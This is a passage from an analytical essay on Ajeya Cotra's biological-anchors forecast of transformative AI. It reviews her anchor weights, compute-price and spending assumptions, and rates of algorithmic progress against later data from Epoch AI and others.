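| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 90% |
| None of these is enough | | 10% | 100% |

Epoch AI's summary gives 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long one, which reverses the figures in Cotra's report.

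### Where the weights come from

Cotra directly estimated an 80% probability that the long-horizon anchor or one requiring less compute would work, and 90% for the evolution anchor or one requiring less. She then set the weights of the four anchors that require the least compute. The long-horizon anchor got what remained of the 80%, and the evolution anchor got the 10-point difference between the two totals.

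Cotra started from the long-horizon anchor because she considered it a "naive" default that leans conservative. It assumes an ordinary network scaled up past the size of the brain, a horizon of subjective months or years, and no shortcut for researchers to find.

This estimate would be too low if existing training methods got stuck before finding a good model, or if the quantities behind it were far off, for example because a model must be many orders of magnitude larger than the brain. Cotra saw no strong reason to expect either. Simple training methods had already produced models with useful skills, above all in language. The models of 2020 were bad at picking up new skills quickly, but they may have been too small. By her framework, they should have been much less capable than a mouse and only somewhat more capable than a bee, which didn't obviously conflict with how they performed.

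Cotra gave the five anchors with the lowest compute requirements a combined probability of 80%, but she could see how someone might put it closer to one third.

She gave the default only 15% because she thought researchers would probably find shortcuts. Human feedback and transfer from shorter tasks could plausibly shrink a horizon of months by two or three orders of magnitude, to hours or days, so she considered the medium horizon the most likely anchor. Shrinking it to minutes would take a reduction of five or six orders of magnitude, but she still gave the short horizon 20%, partly because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the computation in training.

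Cotra gave the genome anchor 10% of the weight, mainly as a guide to what share of training examples must be long. She gave the lifetime anchor 5%, because AI systems need many more examples than people do and no company had yet trained a transformative model with as little compute as this anchor predicts.

### The last 10%

Cotra's 10% for "none of these" assumes that researchers have all the data and training environments they need. She thought 25% was defensible but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%. AI had already made good progress on recognising objects and controlling movement with vastly less computation than evolution used. And 10⁴¹ FLOP is almost twenty orders of magnitude more than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020, enough to train a network over 100 million times larger than the largest of the day. Few experts ever consider a run of that size, so she thought even those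 very pessimistic about machine learning had little basis for being confident it would fail.

The model gives a 10% probability to the case where transformative AI needs more computation than any of the anchors suggest. The anchors don't indicate how much more, so the model assumes that in this case transformative AI doesn't arrive this century. The forecast for 2100 therefore can't exceed 90%, however far prices fall or budgets grow. The actual figure is about 78%. Of the remaining 22 percentage points, 10 come from this assumption and about 12 from requirements within the anchors' range that nobody could afford by 2100. Cotra called the assumption somewhat conservative. According to Epoch AI, she also thought the model's probabilities for late dates were too low, because by then researchers would probably have found routes other than scaling up the algorithms of 2020.

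### Ruling out cheap runs

Some of the distributions extended down to amounts of compute that developers had already used. Cotra had objected to the lifetime anchor on economic grounds, and she applied the same objection to all the distributions. She argued that if AlphaStar's compute, or even a few orders of magnitude more, were enough to train a transformative model, some company would probably have done so already.

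She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ FLOP to zero and made no change above 10²⁷. In between, she kept a share that rises steadily with the order of magnitude:

share kept = (log₁₀ *R* − 23) / 4

Cotra reduced the probability of a 10²⁴ FLOP requirement to a quarter of its original value, 10²⁵ to half and 10²⁶ to three quarters. She then rescaled each distribution to add up to 100%.

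The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's and less than 5% of the others'. It raised the lifetime median to 10²⁸ FLOP. Cotra also used her judgement, not a formula, to account for these losses when she chose the weights. She describes the effect on the lifetime anchor as almost a factor of two, but losing 30% is a factor of only 1.4, which by itself would lower a weight of 7% to about 5%. Her main reason for the small weight must therefore have been how much data AI systems need.

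Developers have since trained models throughout this range. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* counted 11 models above 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and 81 by 2024. A forum post, *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷. None of these models is transformative, so Cotra was right to doubt that such small runs would be enough.

Her argument has held up less well than her conclusion, because she took the absence of a training run as evidence that it wouldn't be worth the money. GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have cost about $200 million at 2020 prices. Several companies could have afforded that, and models of this size turned out to be well worth building. More likely, companies hadn't attempted such runs because they didn't yet know what models trained with so much compute could do.

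Shortages can also delay a profitable run. Transformer reported in 2025 that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, the chips used for training, when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total. Researchers had also found cheaper ways to improve their models. Cotra did allow for cost to some extent. She did not lower the probability of a requirement as large as 10²⁷ FLOP, since such a run would have cost $10 billion in 2020.

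Anyone repeating the cut today could look at what the runs produced instead of relying on the market argument, but they would have to adjust for better algorithms. At the slow end of Cotra's assumed pace, 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 4 × 10²⁷ in 2020. At the threefold yearly gain that Astral Codex Ten takes from Epoch AI, the figure is about 7 × 10²⁹, not far below the short-horizon median. A cut based on the higher figure would remove a sizeable part of the short-horizon anchor, which has 20% of the weight. The cut should still fade out towards the top, because researchers have had little time to get the largest runs to work.

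### One quantity or rival hypotheses?

David Roodman, who reviewed a draft of the report in April 2020, objected to averaging the anchors' distributions. The forum post *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* reproduces his summary. He pointed out that the anchors contradict one another, although in principle they all measure the same thing. He argued that someone with several uncertain measurements of one quantity should multiply the distributions and rescale the result, which favours the values that all the measurements allow. Averaging ignores that the measurements ought to agree.

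As a simplified example, suppose there are only two anchors, and each gives a normal distribution for the base-10 logarithm of the FLOP required. One distribution is centred on 31, the short-horizon median, and the other on 38, the long-horizon median. Both have a standard deviation of 3.

- Averaging gives a centre of 34.5 and a standard deviation of √(3² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.6.
- Multiplying gives a centre of 34.5 and a standard deviation of 3 / √2 ≈ 2.1.

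Averaging and multiplying give distributions with the same centre, but the chance that as little as 10³⁰ FLOP is enough is about 19% with averaging and about 2% with multiplying.

Commenters on the post replied that there's no reason to make the two distributions agree, because the anchors are rival hypotheses and the first transformative model can't have both a short horizon and a long one. Another commenter described a case where AI has to pass only one of several thresholds, so the lowest one counts. If the two toy anchors were independent routes and either was sufficient, the chance that 10³⁰ FLOP is enough would rise to 37%.

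The commenters are right about the formula. Multiplying is valid only if the errors are independent, and five of Cotra's six anchors use the same estimate of the human brain's FLOP/s. The product also doesn't get wider when the measurements disagree more. If the second toy anchor were centred on 45, the product would be centred on 38 with the same standard deviation of 2.1, although the first anchor alone gives only a 1% chance of a value of 38 or more, and the second only a 1% chance of 38 or less.

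Roodman said he mainly wanted to find the least implausible way to reconcile the frameworks, rather than to argue for mechanical multiplication. Cotra's mixture already partly does this, because the three neural network anchors are one formula with an uncertain horizon. The genome anchor also fits if it only sets the share of long examples. These four anchors have 75% of the weight, and the lifetime and evolution anchors remain separate.

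Roodman's alternative would connect those two by modelling two levels of training. At the inner level, training adjusts the parameters of one network, much as an animal learns while it grows up. At the outer level, researchers try out different designs, as evolution did. Each complete inner run is one step of the outer search, so roughly

total compute = compute per training run × number of designs tried

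If one run took 10²⁷ FLOP and researchers had to try 100 designs, the total would be 10²⁹ FLOP. On this view, the lifetime anchor is a clue to how much compute one run needs, and the evolution anchor shows how much an unguided search over designs can use. Evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP equals about 10¹⁷ human childhoods, so the uncertainty shifts to how much of that search engineers can skip. The total would also include the compute for researchers' experiments, whereas Cotra estimates the compute for one large run.

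### How much difference do the other anchors make?

Scott Alexander observed in a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. If only the medium-horizon anchor is kept, he wrote, "the model's estimates barely change". He couldn't tell whether this showed the method working as intended or was just good luck.

The combined distribution's median is close to the medium-horizon anchor's median mostly because of the weights. Cotra judged that anchor the most likely and split the remaining probability evenly around it, with 35% on anchors that require less computation and 35% on higher requirements, including the 10% she did not assign to any anchor. The closeness of the two medians is therefore not independent evidence that she chose the right centre.

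*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply, makes a similar point with a deliberately absurd comparison. A chief economist forecasts growth of 2.5%, with a 10% chance that the return of Christ ends the economy and a 10% chance that aliens share their technology. Telling the prime minister that the extremes cancel out would not be reassuring, because they cast doubt on the rest of the forecast. This is a good answer to Alexander's defence, but it is less fair to Cotra's weights, because the evolution anchor works as a loose upper bound, which does not have to be absurd.

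Alexander also thought METR's results had ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because models can already do tasks that take people much longer than seconds. Without that anchor, the weights would no longer balance, with 15 percentage points below the medium horizon and 35 above it. But he treated METR's task time horizon as the effective horizon length, and METR's results are better evidence for short effective horizons than against them.

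The short-horizon anchor has little effect on the median date but a large effect on the probability for the early years. Under the simplified trends, the largest budget in 2036 could train a model that would have needed about 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is roughly the short-horizon anchor's median, and about 3,000 times less than the medium-horizon anchor's. About half of the short-horizon anchor's 20% weight therefore counts by 2036, which contributes about 10 of the roughly 15 percentage points that Cotra recalled for that year. So the 2036 probability, which mattered most to Open Philanthropy, came largely from an anchor that Alexander's test leaves out.

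## What did the model assume about the price of computation and spending on it, and what happened?

To turn the 2020 training requirement into a date, Cotra forecast how much computation a developer could buy each year. In her model, the number of FLOP a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, and the cost of the largest training run doubles every two years, from $1 billion in 2025 until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP. In her spreadsheet, which uses 2020 dollars, a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and never more than 10²⁴, and the largest economy grows by 3% a year.

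### Why the price would keep falling

Cotra started from Nvidia's V100, then the most advanced chip on the market, which rented for about $1 an hour. A chip rarely reaches its advertised speed in training, because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Cotra assumed that chips would run at about a third of their advertised speed in training, as was typical then. At $1 an hour, her 2020 figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar works out to 2.8 × 10¹³ useful FLOP/s, or an advertised speed of about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

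Her doubling time was a compromise between two trends. From 2008 to 2018, the computation a dollar buys had doubled only every three or four years, probably because of diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and continued through more than one change of technology, so she didn't want to assume the slower pace would last for several more decades. A technical advisor also told her that Nvidia's new A100 was a big improvement on the V100.

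*Transformative AI and Compute*, by the AI hardware researcher Lennart Heim, lists foreseeable improvements over about 20 years. Smaller transistors would give a factor of 3, and chips designed for deep learning a factor of 6. Spreading research costs over longer product lives, lower prices as designs stopped changing, and economies of scale would each give a factor of 2. Together these multiply to 144, or a doubling of computation per dollar every 2.8 years. Ajeya Cotra's assumed doubling time of 2.5 years is slightly faster, which leaves a little room for unforeseen improvements.

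Cotra set a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar because silicon chips can't improve forever, though she would have bet that something like optical computing would eventually beat it. The ceiling makes almost no difference to her median date of 2052, because at her assumed rate of improvement a dollar would buy about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP by then, less than a thousandth of the ceiling.

Cotra had interviewed no hardware experts, and she thought that her price forecasts were the most likely of all her estimates to be "knowably mistaken", according to Rose Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's inputs with those of a forecasting tournament.

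### What happened to prices

The first check supported the model's assumption about the price of computation. Epoch AI collected the prices and speeds of 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that the speed a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72).

Progress has since been faster. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Cotra's assumption works out to 32% a year, just below Epoch's 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. Three years that include one such jump are weak evidence about the next twenty, so the 2006–2021 trend is still the better guide to the long run.

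Cotra's estimate of the starting level of computation per dollar was further off than her estimate of the trend. In 2022 she raised her figure for 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, and Hadshar quotes her three reasons. The V100 was already being replaced in 2020, and the A100 gave two to three times as much computation per dollar. Large companies pay two to three times less than the rental price she had used. Developers had also learned to use about half of a chip's speed instead of a third. Together these corrections multiply to between 6 and 14, and she used 9.5.

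Cotra's revised figure is about right if a dollar pays only for chips, but too high if it also pays for the servers, network, building and power they need. The chips of late 2025 in Epoch's data do about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, or 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in training. If a chip lasts four years and runs at a third of its speed, a dollar spent on chips buys 3.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, almost exactly her revised figure. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post, puts the full cost of a system with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at $4–5 billion, and of one with 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips, planned for 2026 in Abilene, Texas, at $22–28 billion. The same arithmetic gives about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for the first and 1.8 × 10¹⁸ for the second. Cotra's 2020 figure was based on rental prices, which also cover these other costs, so the full cost is the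 fairer comparison. On that basis, computation in 2025 and 2026 was two to four times cheaper than she had originally assumed.

### The billion-dollar run

AlphaStar's training run had cost about $1 million, and Cotra guessed that companies had already done unpublished runs for $2–8 million. Getting from $1 million to $1 billion by 2025 meant doubling the cost every six months. She thought that matched the recent pace and that a company like Google could easily afford it. She argued that deep learning had generated enough excitement for several companies to pay a few hundred million dollars for a run that produced little more than promising research.

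The first billion-dollar training run has taken longer than Cotra's path assumed. Epoch AI found that the cost of the final training run of leading models, counting energy and a share of the hardware's price, has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, while Cotra's path required fourfold growth. If Epoch's trend continues, the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch's data up to July 2026, puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. In 2022, after a fall in technology shares, Cotra thought a billion-dollar run by 2025 was a little less likely than before.

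So developers spent less on a run than she expected and got more computation for each dollar, and the two errors almost cancelled out. Her inputs for 2025 imply a largest run of

$10⁹ × 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Grok-3 and Grok 4, the largest known training runs of 2025, used about 15% and 25% more computation than the model's inputs give for that year. For 2026 the inputs give about 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and GPT-6 Astra used nearly 10²⁷. The 2020 prediction of a 4,000-fold increase in five years was bold and nearly right. Astral Codex Ten's verdict that Cotra was "pretty close" on both price and spending is fair, though it took some luck for the two errors to partly offset each other.

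Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and Cotra's inputs imply almost the same rate up to 2025. The years after 2025 are a harder test. In her model, spending then grows by 41% a year and price-performance by 32%, so the largest training run grows only 1.9-fold a year. GPT-6 Astra used about twice as much compute as Grok 4, which came out the year before. That fits her slower pace, but it's only one comparison. The Abilene system would be large enough for a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a size that her inputs don't reach until late 2028.

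### One run is not a data center

Headlines about AI spending are mostly about data centers, and the figures are far larger than those in Cotra's model. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build. It also estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023.

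Cotra's $1 billion estimate is for the computation used in one training run. If a system costs $4.5 billion and lasts four years, a run that occupies it for three and a half months costs about $330 million, because the system spends the rest of its life training other models, running experiments and serving customers. Her estimate was therefore too high for the cost of a run, although it looks far too low when compared with the $4.5 billion price of the whole system.

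Comparisons with large government projects also mix total investment in AI with the cost of a single training run. Investors have put nearly $1.6 trillion into the whole AI industry since 2013, according to a Reuters report cited by TechRadar, compared with about $36 billion for the Manhattan Project and $250–300 billion for the Apollo programme in today's money. A training run costing $500 million is about 0.002% of American GDP, hundreds of times below Cotra's 1% cap.

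Data centers matter to the forecast because somebody has to build the system before anyone can use a share of it. Epoch's quarterly figures add up to about $39 billion of AI chips sold in 2023 and $196 billion in 2025. The combined performance of the chips sold rose about twelvefold between those years, with a factor of five from higher spending and a factor of 2.4 from better chips. Growth in computation has therefore depended mainly on bigger budgets, which can't keep rising at this rate for very long.

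### Longer runs

Developers have also got more computation out of each system by training for longer. Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018.

Cotra's model has no term for the length of a training run. It doesn't strictly need one, because renting the same chips for twice as long costs twice as much, and the extra cost counts as spending. But anyone who measures spending by the price of the whole system also has to multiply by the length of the run. Longer runs matter for Cotra's forecast because they have let developers spend more on a run without buying more chips, and this source of growth will soon run out.

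A long run has a hidden cost. The developer commits to the chips and algorithms available on the day training starts, while both keep improving. Suppose they improve together at a continuous rate *r* per year, and a model has to be finished by a certain date. A run of *T* years does an amount of work proportional to *T*, but with technology that is *T* years old at the end, so its value is proportional to

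*T* × e^(−*rT*)

The best length for a training run is *T* = 1/*r*, where *r* is the combined rate of hardware and algorithmic progress. Epoch AI estimates that hardware improves by a factor of 1.35 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3, so *r* = ln(1.35 × 3) ≈ 1.4 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch's own estimate, which has a range of about 6 to 14 months. On current trends, leading developers will reach that length around May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from 2025 to 2029.

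Without the factor of 1.4 from longer runs, fivefold growth a year would be about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by buying chips faster or by spreading a run over several sites, but both cost money.

### What the superforecasters expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) and 89 experts answered questions about threats to humanity. Three of the questions, including two about the price of computation and spending on it, nearly matched inputs to Cotra's model, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each.

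| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters' median, 2022 | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | Hundreds of millions by 2026 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2 years, from 2025 | 8.4 years, 2024 to 2050 | About 0.8 years since 2016 |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | About 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁸ for whole systems, 2025 to 2026 |
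| Time for the price to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years since 2023 |

Hadshar says spending in Cotra's model doubles every 2.5 years, while the spreadsheet uses 2 years. Cotra based the doubling time on spending rising from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040, which works out to 2.3 years.

The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. By 2023, Epoch's estimate for the most expensive run had already passed that, though it was still less than a tenth of Cotra's $1 billion. The superforecasters' long-run forecast was much worse. They expected spending to double every 8.4 years, which would bring it to only about $300 million by 2050, but developers reached the hundreds of millions by 2026.

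The superforecasters' price forecasts need more care because the question asked for a chip's retail price at launch, which leaves out the discounts that big companies get and the savings from designing chips for machine learning. Even so, Epoch's 2023 estimate of FLOP per dollar was above 1.5 × 10¹⁸, the top of the superforecasters' 90% range for 2024. The fastest price decline in their range was a halving every 2.6 years, which is slower than any rate in Epoch's interval for the years since 2023.

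Bad data caused some of the error. Five of the eight forecasters in one team used faulty figures, many from an outdated Wikipedia article that left out Nvidia's newest AI chips, so they forecast prices worse than those already available. The spending errors came from the forecasters' reasoning. Most forecasters multiplied the cost of existing projects by a modest factor, whereas Cotra considered what companies could afford and would have a reason to spend. One team observed that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for some years. Another argued that a shortage of text would limit models and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. GPT-4 used about 35 times as much training compute as Chinchilla, and OpenAI did the main part of the training in 2022, the year of the tournament.

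The experts' forecasts were generally about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were. Cotra's method has clearly predicted budgets better so far, although its estimates were too high. Putting the superforecasters' answers into her model would delay its median date for transformative AI to about 2090.

### A ceiling on spending

Cotra based her spending path after 2025 on the finances of large technology companies. In 2019 Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash. The biggest companies were worth close to $1 trillion, and she thought one of them might borrow 10% to 50% of its value for a project as lucrative as transformative AI. She estimated that by 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on such a project. Salaries, data and smaller experiments would make the whole project cost two to ten times as much as the final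 training run, so she allowed about $100 billion for that run.

Cotra set the final limit on spending for a single training run at 1% of a year's GDP, after looking at the most expensive technology projects in American history. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme about 3.6% over its four peak years. By her own ratio, the whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the run itself, or 2% to 10% of a year's GDP. The limit therefore assumes an effort at least as large as the Manhattan Project and possibly well beyond Apollo. Heim accepted in a 2024 Fortune interview that somebody might spend that much on one run, but said that for this "the capabilities need to be quite good".

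Cotra's cap on spending, 1% of American GDP, was $233 billion in 2021. If GDP grows 3% a year, spending on her doubling path reaches the cap in about 2043. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* extrapolated from older data and got 2040, with a range from 2033 to 2062. If training costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year from around $500 million in 2026, they will reach the cap in about 2033.

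Once spending reaches the cap, it can grow only as fast as the economy. The largest run then grows by a factor of about 1.36 a year (1.03 from spending × 1.32 from cheaper computation) instead of 1.9, and a tenfold increase takes seven and a half years instead of under four. In the 2070s the price of computation would also approach its floor. After that, growth would come only from the budget, at 3% a year, and a tenfold increase would take 78 years. By 2100 the largest affordable run is at most about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP. Without better algorithms, that would be enough for the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP but not for the long-horizon median of 10³⁸.

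*Slowdown After 2028* argues that the real slowdown will come much sooner. The computing speed of the largest training systems has grown about 3.55 times a year since 2022. Better price-performance accounts for about 1.4 of that, and the rest comes from budgets growing 2.35 times a year. At this pace the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which the post describes as borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which it argues nobody will pay unless AI has become a huge commercial success by then. Once budgets stop growing, computing speed would grow only 1.4 times a year. It would have risen about 2,000-fold in the six years to 2028, and repeating that increase would take until about 2050.

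The relevant price here is that of the whole system. If systems last four years, a $233 billion run lasting three and a half months would need a system worth about $3 trillion. Even a nine-month run would need one worth over $1 trillion, several times what the world spent on AI chips in 2025. The difficulty of financing the hardware could therefore stop the growth in spending long before a single run costs 1% of GDP.

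Several commenters thought the slowdown would be milder. One expected chip makers' profit margins to collapse once demand stopped growing so fast, and factories to keep adding capacity, giving total growth of about 1.56 times a year. The reply was that margins make up at most 60% of a system's cost, so removing them would be a one-time gain equal to less than three years of growth at the slower pace.

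By 2026, financing for AI computing was becoming harder. Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building. In a study of Anthropic, Epoch AI nevertheless concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. Government funding could also make larger training runs possible. Epoch AI calculated that an American project on the scale of Manhattan or Apollo, relative to GDP, could carry out a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. Cotra's inputs imply a limit of about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for that year and don't reach 2 × 10²⁹ until the mid-2030s.

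## How fast did the model expect algorithms to improve, and how fast did they?

Developers can buy more computation as chips get cheaper and budgets grow, and better algorithms reduce the amount a model needs. For each anchor, Cotra chose a halving time for the computation needed for training and a limit on how far it could fall. With a halving time of *T* years, algorithms become 2^(1/*T*) times as efficient each year.

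| Anchor | Halving time | Gain per year | Limit on the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 1.22× | 100× |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 1.26× | 100× |
| Genome | 3 years | 1.26× | 1,000× |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1.41× | 1,000× |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 1.41× | 10,000× |
| Evolution | 2 years | 1.41× | 100,000× |

Anchors that require more computation have higher limits on algorithmic progress, because Cotra assumed that a model needing more computation in 2020 leaves researchers more room for improvement. These limits matter most late in the century. By 2100 the long-horizon median falls from 10³⁸ to 10³⁴ FLOP and the evolution median from 10⁴¹ to 10³⁶. The largest budget that year, about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP, is enough for both.

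### Where the halving times came from

Cotra relied mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an OpenAI study of image recognition. It measured how many FLOP it took to train later open-source designs to the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half the computation per pass, so it reached that accuracy with 44 times less compute. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7× a year. Over the same period, hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient.

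The result depends somewhat on training details. AlexNet came very close to its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. Stopping there would have reduced the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold and lengthened the halving time by less than two months. Smoothing the schedule that controls the size of each correction often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient.

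Hernandez and Brown also reported a longer trend from outside AI. On fixed hardware, commercial software for a type of optimisation problem had doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. They warned that the head of a company selling such software had designed the benchmark. Cotra's other source, which she had not examined in detail, was a 2013 survey of progress in six areas, including chess and Go. Paul Christiano knew the survey and thought it was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

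Cotra lengthened these figures because all of them came from narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which large groups of researchers could work on directly. Nobody can do that for a transformative model until one exists, so progress has to come indirectly, from ideas that help with images or text and also help with the larger task. She also thought that a transformative model might require progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* similarly limits its findings to AI tasks that had recently attracted a lot of investment.

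These are sensible reasons for a discount, but they don't show how large it should be. Cotra wrote that of the model's four main inputs, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress", and that some readers would reasonably adjust the rate in the other direction. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did expect faster progress, and their answers imply a halving every 1.6 years.

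### What later studies measured

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It started from the Chinchilla equation for a model's prediction error and let each parameter and each training token count for more the later a model appeared. The fitted rates show how many more parameters and tokens an older model would have needed to match a newer one. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two gains multiply.

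The compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of about 2.8× a year. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from roughly 2 to 22 months, but even 22 months is shorter than any halving time Cotra used. Over nine years the trend compounds to a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues urged caution about that number because no comparison in their data showed even a 10,000-fold gain.

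Their method also assumes that all models from the same year use equally good algorithms. The researcher Parker Whitfill pointed out that this can bias the estimate in either direction. If developers with better algorithms also tend to use less compute, the estimate is too high. Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, called this a potentially devastating rebuttal, because the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower, which would put it at or below Cotra's pace. But Whitfill and two co-authors also estimated about 3× a year, with an interval from 2× to 40×.

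Other studies compare models on broad sets of benchmarks instead of text prediction, and get higher rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model. Its main method gives about 6× a year, and Epoch AI lists 10× and 20× for two alternative methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2× to 6×.

| | Gain per year | Halving time |
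|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumptions | 1.2× to 1.4× | 2 to 3.5 years |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7× | 16 months |
| Ho and colleagues, text prediction | 2.8× | 8 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 4.6 months |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess including post-training | 10× | 3.6 months |

The faster estimates are not very precise. A common method is to measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls, which often leaves only a handful of models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain per month, or more than 200 million-fold a year. Ho gave an 80% interval of 2× to 50× for the best guess of 10×, and said the number might change from day to day.

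OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ho calculated that this simple comparison implies algorithms improved by 2× to 5× a year.

Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress was very likely too slow for the abilities that benchmarks measure. Astral Codex Ten puts her rate at 30% a year and the actual one at 200%. The 30% figure is fair for the anchors with the slowest progress, but the rate for the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, is 41% a year. According to Epoch AI, the slow rate may have put the forecast more than a decade too late.

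The limits on total algorithmic progress would have to change along with the rate. At a threefold gain each year, algorithms would reach the short-horizon anchor's 100-fold limit in just over four years and the medium-horizon anchor's 1,000-fold limit in just over six. Using the faster rate with the original limits would mean assuming that progress had already stopped.

### Easy targets, hard targets and scale

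Astral Codex Ten attributes Cotra's underestimate to her choice of evidence. She relied on progress in matching AlexNet, which is an easy task, and measured progress can differ by a factor of ten depending on the difficulty of the task. Researchers have already found most of the compute savings on easy tasks, but there is still a lot of room to improve at the frontier.

Scale also matters, because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models, changed one part of the design at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. The changes they tested, plus published estimates for others, accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold.

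Most of the missing gain appeared when the researchers compared designs at different sizes. The transformer, the design behind GPT-3, replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's summary of the experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times more efficient than an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage. The switch to the Chinchilla proportions contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360, or 2.1× a year since 2012.

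The 352-fold gain from the transformer rests on a long extrapolation, since the largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Assuming it is roughly right, it doesn't lower Cotra's requirement, because she counts only progress after 2020 and Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. The remaining gain is 3.7 × 2.6, or about tenfold, and some of that also came before 2020. Even if all of it came between 2020 and 2023, the rate would be about 2.1× a year.

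In a more extreme example, Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers, all using the mixture-of-experts design. The series improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over them grows with size, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about 2×. A yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little without a starting algorithm, and estimates that start in 2012 can be too high for a forecasting model that starts in 2020.

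Algorithmic progress could be faster for the largest runs. Cotra's central compute requirements are many orders of magnitude above any run so far, and a new algorithm whose advantage grows with scale would save more compute there than in today's models. She also set larger limits on algorithmic progress for the higher anchors, which is consistent with this, though nobody has measured algorithmic progress near that scale.

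### Better data and training after the main run

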